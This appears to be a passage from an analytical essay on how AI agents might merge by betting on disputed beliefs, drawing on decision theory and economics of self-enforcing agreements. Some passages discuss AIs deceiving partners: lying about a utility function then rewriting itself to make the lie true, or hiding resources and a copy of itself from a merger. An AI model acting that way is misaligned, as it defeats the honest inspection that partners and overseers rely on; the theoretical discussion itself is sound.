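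Dai also sketched this as a game. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program, and the players can then let the machines move for them. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players submit a program that cooperates if everyone has handed over control and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by acting differently.

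In the bet over the cake, Bob has to transfer his resources before the cake looks red. He is willing to transfer everything while he expects green, but once he sees red he would rather keep his half. The transfer also has to be complete. If Bob hides some resources and a copy of himself, somebody with his interests will still be around after he loses. Alice can learn what is in the new machine by monitoring its construction, but not what Bob has left out of it, and the fallback in the code works only if the machine can detect that he held something back. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology.

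### What the inspection cannot reveal

Ngo objected that secure joint construction solves the problem only when the code contains an explicit utility function. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, Alice can check every number in it and still not know its goals. Dai had suggested earlier that AIs wouldn't need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode these functions and optimise for a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected AIs that could do this to outcompete those that couldn't, because they would coordinate better.

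Dai worried that if agents with explicit goals can merge easily, everyone else will come under pressure to simplify their own goals before they understand them. Ngo gave examples of how simpler goals make merging easier. Companies come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value, and they merge fairly often. Royal marriages could unite countries because a royal family's interests were simpler than a country's. But Ngo was more hopeful than Dai, because most existing agents don't want their goals simplified and could coordinate to resist the pressure.

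Ngo also argued that an agent might lie about its utility function and then make the lie true. For example, it could claim that it gets very angry without cake and then rewrite itself so that it does, and the inspection would confirm the claim.

Bob would gain by changing himself so that going without cake is worth −100 to him instead of 0, if the starting weights stayed equal. After a red cake, giving it all to Alice would score 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17 and splitting it would score 20, so the robot would split it. It would still give Bob all of a green cake. Bob would then expect 29 and Alice would expect 18. Since he would always get at least half the cake, he would suffer the −100 outcome only if the negotiations failed and left him with none.

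Dai replied that the merger should depend on each side's real utility function, which the other side might work out from records of its training. A superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubted this, because a more intelligent AI would also be better at deceiving. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable might not help either, since a sincere change of goals looks much like getting better at hiding them. He added that if AIs could discover each other's real goals, they wouldn't need secure joint construction. That last claim is too strong, because Alice may know exactly what Bob wants and still need something to stop him taking half of her cake.

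Another participant thought that advanced AIs might learn to reveal their internals to each other verifiably, perhaps simultaneously. AIs that could show they were honest would choose to, because they would get better deals. The participant compared this to the Cold War, when each superpower supposedly left some of the other's spies alone so that those spies could report that no attack was coming. Revealing internals would expose an ordinary lie, but Bob's new dread of going without cake is real, so inspection would expose it only if his internals also showed when and why he acquired it.

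### Paying after losing

If the components remain, they may still honour a lost bet because of how they make decisions. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is the classic test. Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Omega explains all this and asks you for $100, and you will never meet it again.

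Paying gains you nothing now, but before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its original standpoint and follows it, so it pays even after learning that the coin landed tails. After each observation, an updateful agent reconsiders which action is best from then on, so it keeps its money when it learns the same result. The two agents differ over whether learning the result should change how they judge the policy.

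Bob's position after a red cake is much like that of someone who has seen tails. If he could seize half the cake and Alice foresaw this, she would insist on a split instead of the bet, and Bob originally valued the split at 7 less than the bet. An updateless Bob therefore lets Alice eat the whole cake, while an updateful Bob takes half.

Alice doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose she bets only if she judges Bob reliable. The table shows what Bob expects before the robot looks.

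| | Alice judges him reliable | Alice judges him unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Bob would honour the bet | 27 | 20 |
| Bob would seize half | 29 | 20 |

If she judges either kind of Bob correctly with probability a, a reliable Bob expects 27a + 20(1 − a) and an unreliable one expects 20a + 29(1 − a). Bob does better by being reliable when a is above 9/16, or about 56%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

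*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game to show that such policies can matter even when nobody announces a prediction. A player draws a high or low card and may show it. If she shows every low card, her opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, even when she holds one and would rather show it. *Embedded Agency* describes updateless decision theory as a proposal that lets an agent keep this secret.

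*Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies Critch's theorem to a coalition whose members coordinate their own policies instead of building a robot. In that kind of merger, enforcement would depend entirely on the members' dispositions.

### Can a rational agent bind itself?

The clearest case for paying is Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay on arrival. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares two such travellers. One follows causal decision theory and judges an action by its effects. He knows he would break a promise to pay, because paying gains him nothing once he is in town, so he would welcome a way to bind himself. The other follows functional decision theory and considers what his decision procedure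 should output, given that the driver's prediction depends on the same procedure. He pays voluntarily, and the better the driver is at predicting, the less he needs a binding promise.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that the correct theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Causal decision theory fails this test, because it implies that people who follow it should change how they make decisions as soon as possible. But some of its defenders, including the philosophers Burgess and Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. On their view, Bob could be right to want to be bound before the robot looks and right to break free afterwards.

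*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says that updateful agents cannot precommit, because they revise their plans whenever their situation changes. This is too strong unless it means that they cannot bind themselves just by deciding to. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) lists other ways an agent can bind itself, such as putting money in escrow, making a public commitment, or rewiring its own motives if it has access to them. It makes an exception for a future self that has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences.

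The wiki article *Counterfactual mugging* describes that problem as purely about what to do if you did not precommit. Nesov's victim learns about the game only after the coin has landed, but Alice and Bob know the rules before the robot looks. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a causal decision theorist would also choose to be governed by whole policies, to stop its aims from drifting. Both schools therefore give Bob a reason to bind himself in advance. If he has not and the cake is red, only the updateless school still gives him a reason to honour the bet.

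*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) considers an agent in that position, which has made no commitment but realises that it would have liked to, and acts as if it had. The example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000 in the first box, and puts $1 million in the second only if it predicts that the agent will take just the second. An agent that would take both boxes even after seeing the million will almost always find the second box empty.

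That agent has an obvious incentive to change, but someone who has just seen tails may still ask why a lost opportunity should count. One reader of Nesov's puzzle answered with a more ordinary case. Two lottery tickets remain at $100 each, and one will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Several readers agreed that you owe him $100. Others pointed out that you will still live next to him but will never see Omega again.

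Another reader imagined a second being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. With Nesov's sums, paying is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting this second being instead of Omega is below about 33%. So the best disposition depends on whom an agent expects to deal with. A component that mostly meets partners who give in to threats might do better if it is known for refusing to accept a lost bet.

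The wiki article also describes a symmetric version in which the case for paying is stronger. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. An updateless agent always gains $9,900, while an updateful one gets nothing. The bet on a single cake is different, because honouring it leaves the loser with nothing. A merger that settles many bets on unrelated questions is closer to the symmetric version, since a component that others trust can expect to win some of them.

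Everyone agrees about a fair coin's odds, but in a merger Bob's expected 27 depends on his own 90% confidence in green, and each red cake is evidence against it. One reader of Nesov's puzzle asked why anybody should act on an old prior instead of what they believe now. Bob's reason is that Alice would not have bet with someone who planned to switch. But if he now thinks the odds were always, say, 90% red, then by those odds honouring the bet was worth 3 to him, and a split would have been worth 20.

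*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* defines the updateless choice as the one your past self would have committed to if it had all your present information. Taken literally, this would release Bob from his bet, because his past self would have known that the cake was red. For the bet to bind him, his past self has to know the rules but not the result.

Even then, Bob's original prior determines how he uses everything he learns later. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an updateless mind never needs to avoid information, because it never accepted that it should do what is best in its current branch. The post's author agreed that such an agent can learn, but replied that its prior determines whether it will act on what it learns, and may rule this out when others could take advantage. An updateless Bob with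 a bad prior would be a very reliable partner but might lose almost everything. *Embedded Agency* adds that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. If the cake were a colour that neither component had imagined, Bob would have no original judgement to follow.

### An agent with no loser inside it

Critch's proof treated the merged agent as a single agent that didn't know how a hidden coin had landed, and so didn't know whether to serve Alice or Bob. If the merged agent adopts this mixed outlook as its own, seeing a red cake leads it to conclude that feeding Alice was probably right all along. It doesn't overrule Bob, and no part of it is disappointed.

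Such an agent doesn't need to be updateless to honour the bet. In Critch's setting, it can carry out the best policy just by picking the best action at each step, given its current outlook.

Suppose an agent can revise itself, and its builders gave it fixed, equal weights as its goal and added the bet as a separate rule. After a red cake, that goal scores splitting the cake at 20 and giving it all to Alice at 15, so the agent would have a reason to delete the rule. An agent with the mixed outlook scores splitting at 20 and giving it all to Alice at 27, so it has no reason to change anything. Builders who want the bet to last should therefore put the shifting weights into the agent's goal.

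That reasoning assumes the agent judges each revision by its current outlook. It might instead notice that the hidden coin is a fiction, and reset its weights to be equal or freeze them at their current values. Critch's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes an agent whose prior and goals change only through observation. Critch also knew of no equivalent of the step-by-step result for machines that others can copy or simulate. A merged agent in that situation might need to be updateless after all.

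The claim that there is no loser is most convincing when a successor has fully replaced both components. Nobody is then left to seize the cake, which removes the danger of defection but doesn't show that the bet was fair. Bob goes hungry if he still exists, and even if he has shut down, whatever he wanted for its own sake, such as the survival of a forest, can still fail to happen. People care about what happens after they die in the same way, which is why they write wills.

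Critch's result shows that two descriptions of a merged agent lead to the same policy, so it doesn't tell us what is inside the agent. An agent made of conflicting parts and one with a single mixed outlook could behave identically until one of the parts found a way to act alone.

### Do parts persist in a trained network?

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) describe a language model as a combination of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They combine subagents by raising each one's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling them so that the probabilities add up to one.

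Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different subagents. Suppose a network chooses red and green half the time each. It could be an equal combination of a subagent that chooses red 90% of the time and one that chooses it 10% of the time, or of two that choose it 60% and 40% of the time. We can also pick some of the subagents in advance, whatever they favour, and find others that combine with them to produce the same network. So if a network behaves like a combination of Alice and Bob, this doesn't show that it contains either of them.

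Lee and colleagues also study when subagents benefit from combining. In their model, two subagents can never both gain when there are only two possible outcomes, but they sometimes can when there are three or more. In Critch's model, Alice and Bob both expect to gain from a bet on just two colours, because that model keeps beliefs separate from values. Lee and colleagues derive a subagent's welfare from its own probabilities, so it has no separate beliefs to bet on. They also analyse one step at a time, so their model does not cover weights that shift as evidence comes in.

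One of their results does apply to the incentive to defect. An agent can gain by joining a group while one of its subagents loses. A nation might likewise benefit from a merger that harms one of its factions, giving that faction a reason to break the agreement even if the national government was content.

Another theorem covers training that increases the weight of a helpful persona, one of the characters a language model can adopt, while allowing the model's overall behaviour to change only slightly. If no persona on the helpful side loses weight, and the increase is large enough compared with the permitted change, some opposed persona must gain weight. By analogy, promoting the winner's part of a merged network under such a limit might strengthen a part that opposes it. But the theorem takes the set of personas as given and doesn't provide a way to find them.

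The paper's results are mathematical, and no experiment in it identifies lasting subagents in a real network. To show that Bob survived a merger inside such a network, researchers would need to find a part of it that pursued his aims across many different situations and could still influence the network's actions after its weight fell.

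## Can the agreement limit losses, and at what cost?

If Alice and Bob cannot fully bind the loser to the agreement, they can still promise the loser enough to make staying worthwhile. They might want such a promise even if neither could leave, to soften the loss. Either way, the promise makes the bet smaller, so each expects to gain less from it beforehand.

### The price of a floor

A floor is a minimum that a component keeps whatever the merged agent observes. Suppose that after either colour, the loser must have an expected utility of at least f. The cheapest way to provide this is for the robot to split the cake with probability f/20 and otherwise give it all to the winner. The loser then gets f on average. The winner gets 30 − f/2, because each split costs the winner 10 and gives the loser 20. Alice and Bob each think they have a 90% chance of winning, so each values the policy at

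0.9 × (30 − f/2) + 0.1 × f = 27 − 0.35f.

| Floor f | Chance of a split | Winner's average | Each expects beforehand | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 27.5 | 25.25 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 25 | 23.5 | 35 |
| 15 | 3/4 | 22.5 | 21.75 | 37.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

At a floor of 20, there is no bet left. As the floor rises, the components actually get more, even though they expect to get less, so they lose only by their own forecasts.

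The more confident the components are, the more they expect to give up for a floor. If each had a confidence of p instead of 0.9, it would expect to give up 1.5p − 1 per unit of floor. This is almost 0.49 at 99% confidence and zero at 2/3, where the bet is worth no more than a split. The components that most need protection from their own confidence therefore expect to give up the most for it.

Setting a minimum weight instead of a minimum utility works badly here. If the minimum were 30%, Bob would still get no cake after red, because he needs a third of the weight to get any. If it were 35%, the robot would always split the cake and there would be no bet. A minimum weight is more useful when the agent can divide a resource finely. With logarithmic utility, for example, a tenth of the weight gives a person a tenth of the resource.

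A floor also weakens the reward for forecasting well. With a floor of f, the gap between winning and losing is 30 − 1.5f, so a floor of 10 halves it. But the floor also reduces the temptation to feign doubt. When Alice reported honestly, Bob gained 2 by claiming to be only 50% sure of green, and a floor cuts that gain to 2 − 0.1f because it already gives him some of the insurance he was lying to get.

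### A loser who is free to leave

Suppose the loser can walk away after the robot has looked, and would then get f. A self-enforcing agreement, one that every component prefers to keep at every point, must therefore give the loser at least f whichever colour the robot sees. This is the same requirement as before, so the best self-enforcing bet is again worth 27 − 0.35f to each component. Critch asks that a merger beat each component's outside option at the start. Self-enforcement also requires the merger to give each component at least its outside option after the bet.

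If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to split the cake, someone who loses the toss would want to leave too, so the toss must happen after it is too late to leave. The robot could avoid the toss if it could cut smaller pieces. If a quarter of a cake were worth 10 and three quarters were worth 25, it could meet a floor of 10 by always giving a quarter to the person whose beliefs proved wrong.

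An agreement does worse if it ignores the loser's option to leave. Suppose leaving is worth 10 to the loser and disrupts the robot, so the winner gets only 15. If the bet has no floor, the loser leaves whichever colour comes up, and the bet is worth 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.5 to each agent beforehand. A floor of 10 gives the loser enough to stay and raises that value to 23.5.

Alice and Bob may not know exactly what leaving would be worth. If they set the floor at 10 and the true figure is 8, each gives up 0.7 unnecessarily. If it is 12, the loser leaves, and each has an expected value of 14.7 instead of the 22.8 that a floor of 12 would have provided. When a breakdown is this damaging, it makes sense to risk setting the floor too high rather than too low.

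If only Bob can leave, protecting him lowers what Alice can expect, and she gets no protection herself. She expects 27 − 0.45f and he expects 27 + 0.1f, where f is the value of his exit. If she could have had half a cake without the robot, she will refuse these terms once f exceeds about 15.6, unless he compensates her with some of his green cake.

### How lasting agreements adjust

Most mergers would settle more than one bet, so a component deciding whether to leave would consider what it could still gain by staying. Economists have worked out the best self-enforcing agreements for such cases, at first for parties who share the same beliefs. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who can each abandon their contract at any time and trade at the market wage, which fluctuates. The worker dislikes risk and the firm does not, so both gain if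 the firm pays a steady wage. But the worker is tempted to leave when the market wage is high, and the firm is tempted to hire someone else for less when it is low. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which neither would leave. The best contract keeps the wage unchanged while it is inside the current range, and otherwise moves it by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

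Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, extended this rule to two households that both dislike risk and help each other through bad harvests. In their model, a household that breaks the agreement has to live on its own income from then on, and may also suffer a penalty such as public disgrace. The rule concerns the ratio of the households' weights:

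1. For each possible pair of harvests, find the range of ratios at which both households would stay.
2. If last year's ratio lies inside this year's range, keep it.
3. If it lies outside, move it to the nearest end of the range. The household that would have left is now indifferent between staying and leaving.
4. Start from the new ratio next year, and do not go back to the old one.

For example, suppose that each year one of two households, with equal probability, grows two thirds of their combined harvest and the other grows one third. Both have logarithmic utility, so a household's share of the food equals its share of the weight. After each harvest there is a 75% chance of another. When the first household grows more, both are willing to continue if the first household's share is between 58% and 67%. When the second grows more, the range for the first household's share is 33% to 42%.

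If the households begin with equal weights and the first has the good harvest, its share rises to 58%. It stays there until the other household has the good harvest, and then drops to 42%. The households are therefore partly insured, since their shares move between 42% and 58% instead of between 33% and 67%.

The fourth step distinguishes this agreement from a simple exchange of gifts. A household that gives food away this year will keep a larger share until the other has a reason to leave, so its gift is partly a loan. It gives more now because it expects that larger share. Ligon and colleagues compare this agreement with a simpler one that returns to the original ratio whenever it can, and find that the simpler one allows much less risk sharing.

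Patience changes how far the weights have to move. If the chance of another harvest in the example were above about 83%, the two ranges would overlap and the households could share equally forever. Below two thirds, they could not sustain any sharing. Ligon and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist in general. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996) similarly concludes that sufficiently patient people end up fully insured in the long run, while less patient people never do.

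Ligon and colleagues show that the threat behind these agreements can survive renegotiation. If one household breaks its word, the other could demand the best terms that the offender would still accept, instead of ending all cooperation, which both would want to undo. The wronged household would then have no reason to renegotiate, because no arrangement that the offender would keep could give it more.

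They also tested the model on food consumption and income data from three Indian villages. It predicted households' consumption better than either full insurance or the simpler arrangement, and it explained how consumption responded to changes in income. It explained differences in households' average consumption less well, as richer households consumed less than it predicted. So the rule seems to capture something about how people adjust agreements they are free to leave, although these villagers were sharing risks rather than betting on disputed facts.

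### Adding different beliefs

Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, combined the two kinds of change in weight. Let R be component 1's weight divided by component 2's. After an observation o, their rule first multiplies R by P₁(o)/P₂(o), where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the components gave to o just before it happened. This is the ordinary bet-like shift. If the result lies between L(o), the lowest ratio at which component 1 would stay, and H(o), the highest at which component 2 would stay, the rule keeps it. Otherwise, the rule moves it to the nearer limit.

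In the cake example, Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. If Bob can get something by leaving, the ratio has to come back down to 2. At that ratio, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so it can choose between them with whatever odds keep Bob from leaving. When the components have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal, and the rule reduces to the one for the two households.

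Suppose that, over a series of cakes, either component would leave if its weight fell below 10%. (In the model, this limit depends on the component's beliefs and on what it would get by leaving.) Bob's weight can then take only three values: 10%, 50% and 90%. Each red cake moves it down one step and each green cake moves it up one, except that it can't go below 10% or above 90%. If Alice is right and 90% of cakes look red, Bob will have 10% of the weight about 89% of the time, 50% about 10% of the time, and 90% about 1% of the time. Without the limit, his weight would shrink towards zero.

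Beker and Espino prove a general version of this for two agents with fixed beliefs, under a mild condition on how those beliefs differ. The weights never converge, but they have a stable long-run distribution, and each agent's consumption stays above some positive minimum whether its beliefs are right or wrong. So the tendency of markets to ruin bad forecasters depends on those forecasters being unable to leave.

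Freedom to leave makes the households' fortunes less equal, because it prevents them from fully insuring each other when they share their harvest, but it makes Alice's and Bob's fortunes more equal, because it prevents either from losing everything when they bet. The components of a real merger would probably pool the risks whose odds they agree on and bet on the rest. Making it harder to leave would then improve their insurance but increase the losses from their bets.

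How much a loser keeps depends on what happens after it leaves the agreement. In Beker and Espino's model, it must live on its own income for ever. Leaving is much easier in Cao's *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (2014). Traders can borrow only against an asset they own, so a trader who loses a bet can hand over the asset, keep all future income and start trading again at once. Cao notes that this better outside option puts tighter limits on borrowing.

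Traders with wrong beliefs also survive in Cao's model, but the proof guarantees only that their consumption stays above a minimum. This minimum can be tiny, because a trader who expects a fortune may give up nearly everything now to bet more. Suppose a trader has logarithmic utility, values each period 90% as much as the one before, and always has an income of at least half the total. Cao's formula then guarantees only about 1/512 of that income. Actual consumption could be far higher, but a component that wants real protection should ask for a specific amount, not just survival.

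Protecting a bad forecaster from losses also preserves the forecaster's influence. In one of Cao's simulations, traders could buy the asset but not borrow against it, and the over-optimistic ones accumulated it, pushing up its price. When they could borrow, they ended up with little financial wealth. The ban on borrowing had limited the harm they did to themselves, so their mistakes went on affecting everyone else. Similarly, a merged agent judges what is good for Bob by Bob's own beliefs. If his weight never falls far, the agent may keep spending shared resources preparing for green cakes that hardly ever come, which does not help Alice and may not help him.

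### Updating more slowly

Another approach is to make every observation move the weights less. Gamblers do something similar when they stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly criterion recommends. If Alice and Bob each had $50 and staked half the Kelly amount on the colour, a red cake would leave Alice with $70 and Bob with $30, instead of $90 and $10.

The table shows Bob's weight under four rules, if he and Alice start with equal weights and keep their opinions.

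| Rule | After one red cake | After two | After three | After a green cake follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shift | 10% | 1.2% | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| Half the Kelly stake | 30% | 17% | 10% | 30% |
| Full shift, minimum of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Fixed weights | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If Alice is right that 90% of cakes look red, Bob still loses nearly everything with half stakes, but it takes almost five times as long. Once he has little weight left, the odds against him grow by about 0.37 nats per cake instead of 1.76.

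The drawback of this delay is that the merged agent's later decisions go wrong. According to a comment on *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, if everyone stakes the same fraction, the first round of bets is at the right prices, but the weights then change less than they should. The error depends on the order of events. A red cake is as strong evidence for Alice as a green cake is for Bob, so under the full shift, one of each restores equal weights. With half stakes, Bob has about 55% of the weight if the green cake comes second and 45% if it comes first.

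For a single cake, updating more slowly either changes nothing or removes the bet. At half the Kelly stake, a red cake gives Alice 70% of the weight, enough to get her the whole cake. Below about 42% of the Kelly stake, her weight stays under two thirds, so the robot splits every cake. To make the bet smaller without removing it, Alice and Bob could set a floor instead of slowing the weights.

### One pooled belief

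Alice and Bob could also agree that the merged agent should have one set of beliefs and fixed weights. The agent could still learn. If it started by treating their two models as equally likely, it would be 90% confident in Alice's after seeing a red cake. It would then rely mostly on her model to serve both of them, and Bob's wishes would count for as much as before.

Pooling beliefs protects a loser more completely than a floor does, and may even benefit the loser. Suppose the colour of the first cake shows which of two shops will be open tomorrow, and both Alice and Bob want bread. Under bet-like weight shifting, a merged agent that has seen red still judges Bob's interests by Bob's model, and gives him little weight. With a pooled belief, the agent would send someone to the right shop for both of them.

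The components give up any gain that depends on their disagreement, so Dai's two AIs with a safe would not merge on these terms. A component that is sure of its model may also think that averaging it with a bad one wastes knowledge. This objection would vanish if the components came to share the pooled belief, because fixed weights would then be Pareto optimal by their own beliefs. But if they have only agreed to let the agent act on it, Alice and Bob will still want to make side bets.

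### Restricting what the components can bet on

The agreement could instead let weights respond to only some events. Blume and colleagues tested several such restrictions in a simulated economy with two traders. In each period one trader receives two thirds of the total income and the other one third, so they have a good reason to insure each other. If they disagree about who is more likely to get the larger share, they will also bet on it.

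Blume and colleagues compared unrestricted trading with three alternatives. Under the first, traders could only borrow and lend at a fixed return, so no payment depended on who was lucky. Under the second, they could trade anything but could not owe more than two years' average income. The third was a tax on trades. Each trader's belief could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. For each rule, Blume and colleagues took the combination of beliefs that was worst for the worse-off trader and calculated that trader's welfare using the true probabilities. The table shows each result as the constant share of total income that would give that trader the same welfare.

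| Rule | True chance is 50% | Worst case, true chance from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted trading | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| Borrowing and lending only | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| Limit on debt | 48.0% | 47.1% |
| Tax on trades | 48.1% | 44.8% |

All three restrictions help in the worst case, but in different ways. A limit on debt caps how much a trader can lose. A tax only slows the losses, as smaller stakes would, and it also slows a trader's recovery. Allowing only borrowing and lending removes direct bets on who will be lucky, but it also removes insurance against bad luck. Restricting bets by subject has this weakness because the same event can be both a risk that the components want to share and a fact they dispute, so a rule that stops the weights from responding to the event prevents the insurance as well as the bet.

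The results suggest a way to choose a limit. Traders with identical beliefs would borrow up to 33% of a year's average income to insure each other. The best limit in the simulation was 36%, which allows this borrowing and little more. Components could similarly work out how far their weights would need to move if they agreed about the facts, and set the limit slightly above that.

These figures come from a worst-case method that evaluates a society by its worse-off member, so they lean towards caution. If the traders' beliefs were all within about one percentage point of the truth, unrestricted trading would do better than borrowing and lending alone. Blume and colleagues consider the lack of incentives in their model its most important limitation, since the restrictions they study do not affect how much there is to share. In a merger, restrictions might affect that amount, because a protected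 component has less reason to supply a good model or check its forecasts.

### Influence secured in advance

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with one another. He suggests that even a "dumb" subagent might keep considerable influence as the others become more intelligent, because it secured that influence early. His examples include people whose childhood goals still affect their behavior, and the American states, which kept rights of their own when they formed a union. Such an arrangement would give Bob permanent influence, whether or not his forecasts came true.

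Ngo recognises that something must make such a promise binding. The stronger subagents will be under great pressure to break it, especially if the weaker one was badly mistaken and they must now give up a lot to satisfy its wishes. The weaker one may also have been unable to predict whether they would keep their word, which undermines the usual argument that an agent should be trustworthy because others can foresee what it will do. He suggests that symmetry might help. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so every version of the agent might gain from a habit of keeping commitments.

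That argument fits successive versions of one agent better than rival components. Each version will eventually depend on a later one, but Alice may never again depend on Bob once she has nearly all the weight. The argument would apply to her if many bets remained and she thought she might lose some of them, which is also when the limited-commitment models predict that agreements will hold.

Ngo's other reason for optimism is that old promises may become easier to keep, because a more capable agent has more resources and can satisfy its earlier selves with a small part of them. This depends on whether the components promise a fixed amount or a share. If Alice guarantees Bob one cake a week and the robot later finds a thousand, she will barely notice the loss. But if she guarantees him a tenth of everything, the amount she owes grows with her wealth, and so does the temptation to break the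 promise. A fixed amount is therefore easier to sustain, but it leaves Bob with a shrinking share of what the merged agent controls.

If many subagents have a say in every decision, the agent may also become slow and muddled, as old organisations do. Ngo proposes clear boundaries between the subagents' areas of responsibility, or occasional reorganisations, but a weak subagent might reasonably fear that a reorganisation would be used against it. He calls all of these ideas speculative, and they do not yet include a formula for how much influence a subagent should keep.

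### Were the lost gains ever available?

The obvious objection to all these limits is that they leave mutual gains unclaimed. Blume and colleagues describe this as economists' conventional wisdom about restrictions on trade. Any floor makes both Alice and Bob worse off by their own beliefs.

This assumes that they could have had the full bet. If the loser can leave and get 10, no agreement that the loser will keep is worth more than 23.5 to both. They miss out on the other 3.5 because they cannot make a binding promise, and removing the floor would not recover it. The agreement would break down, and they would get whatever that leaves them instead of an expected 23.5. Beker and Espino therefore compare an agreement only with others that nobody would leave, and by that standard a floor set at the value of leaving wastes nothing.

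The objection is sound when the floor is higher than the value of leaving. Suppose leaving is worth only 5, but the agreement guarantees the loser 10. By their own beliefs, each could have expected 25.25 without the extra protection, and each gives up 1.75 by accepting it. They need some other reason to accept it, such as doubt about their forecasts or the view that a bet resting on contradictory beliefs is no real gain.

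Slower updating, a pooled belief and a ban on certain bets are also not based on what a loser could get by leaving. They may therefore prevent gains that the components could have kept, and still leave a loser with a reason to go. If Bob could get half a cake elsewhere even after the bet, half stakes would not stop him from leaving, because he would still get nothing from a red cake. A limit based on the exit constraint avoids both problems, provided the components can estimate what leaving is worth.

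They could also spend something to make leaving harder, for instance by handing their resources to a jointly built successor. Reducing the value of leaving from 10 to 0 would raise what each expects from 23.5 to 27, but it would also take 10 from whoever lost and reduce the actual total from 35 to 30. An outsider who trusted neither forecast would advise them not to spend anything on it.

A floor that guarantees more than a party would get by leaving needs its own enforcement, and not only against the winner. Before the robot looks at the cake, Alice and Bob would both prefer to cancel the extra protection, because each expects the other to need it. They will cancel it before the robot looks unless they have given up the power to change the agreement together or somebody else can hold them to it.
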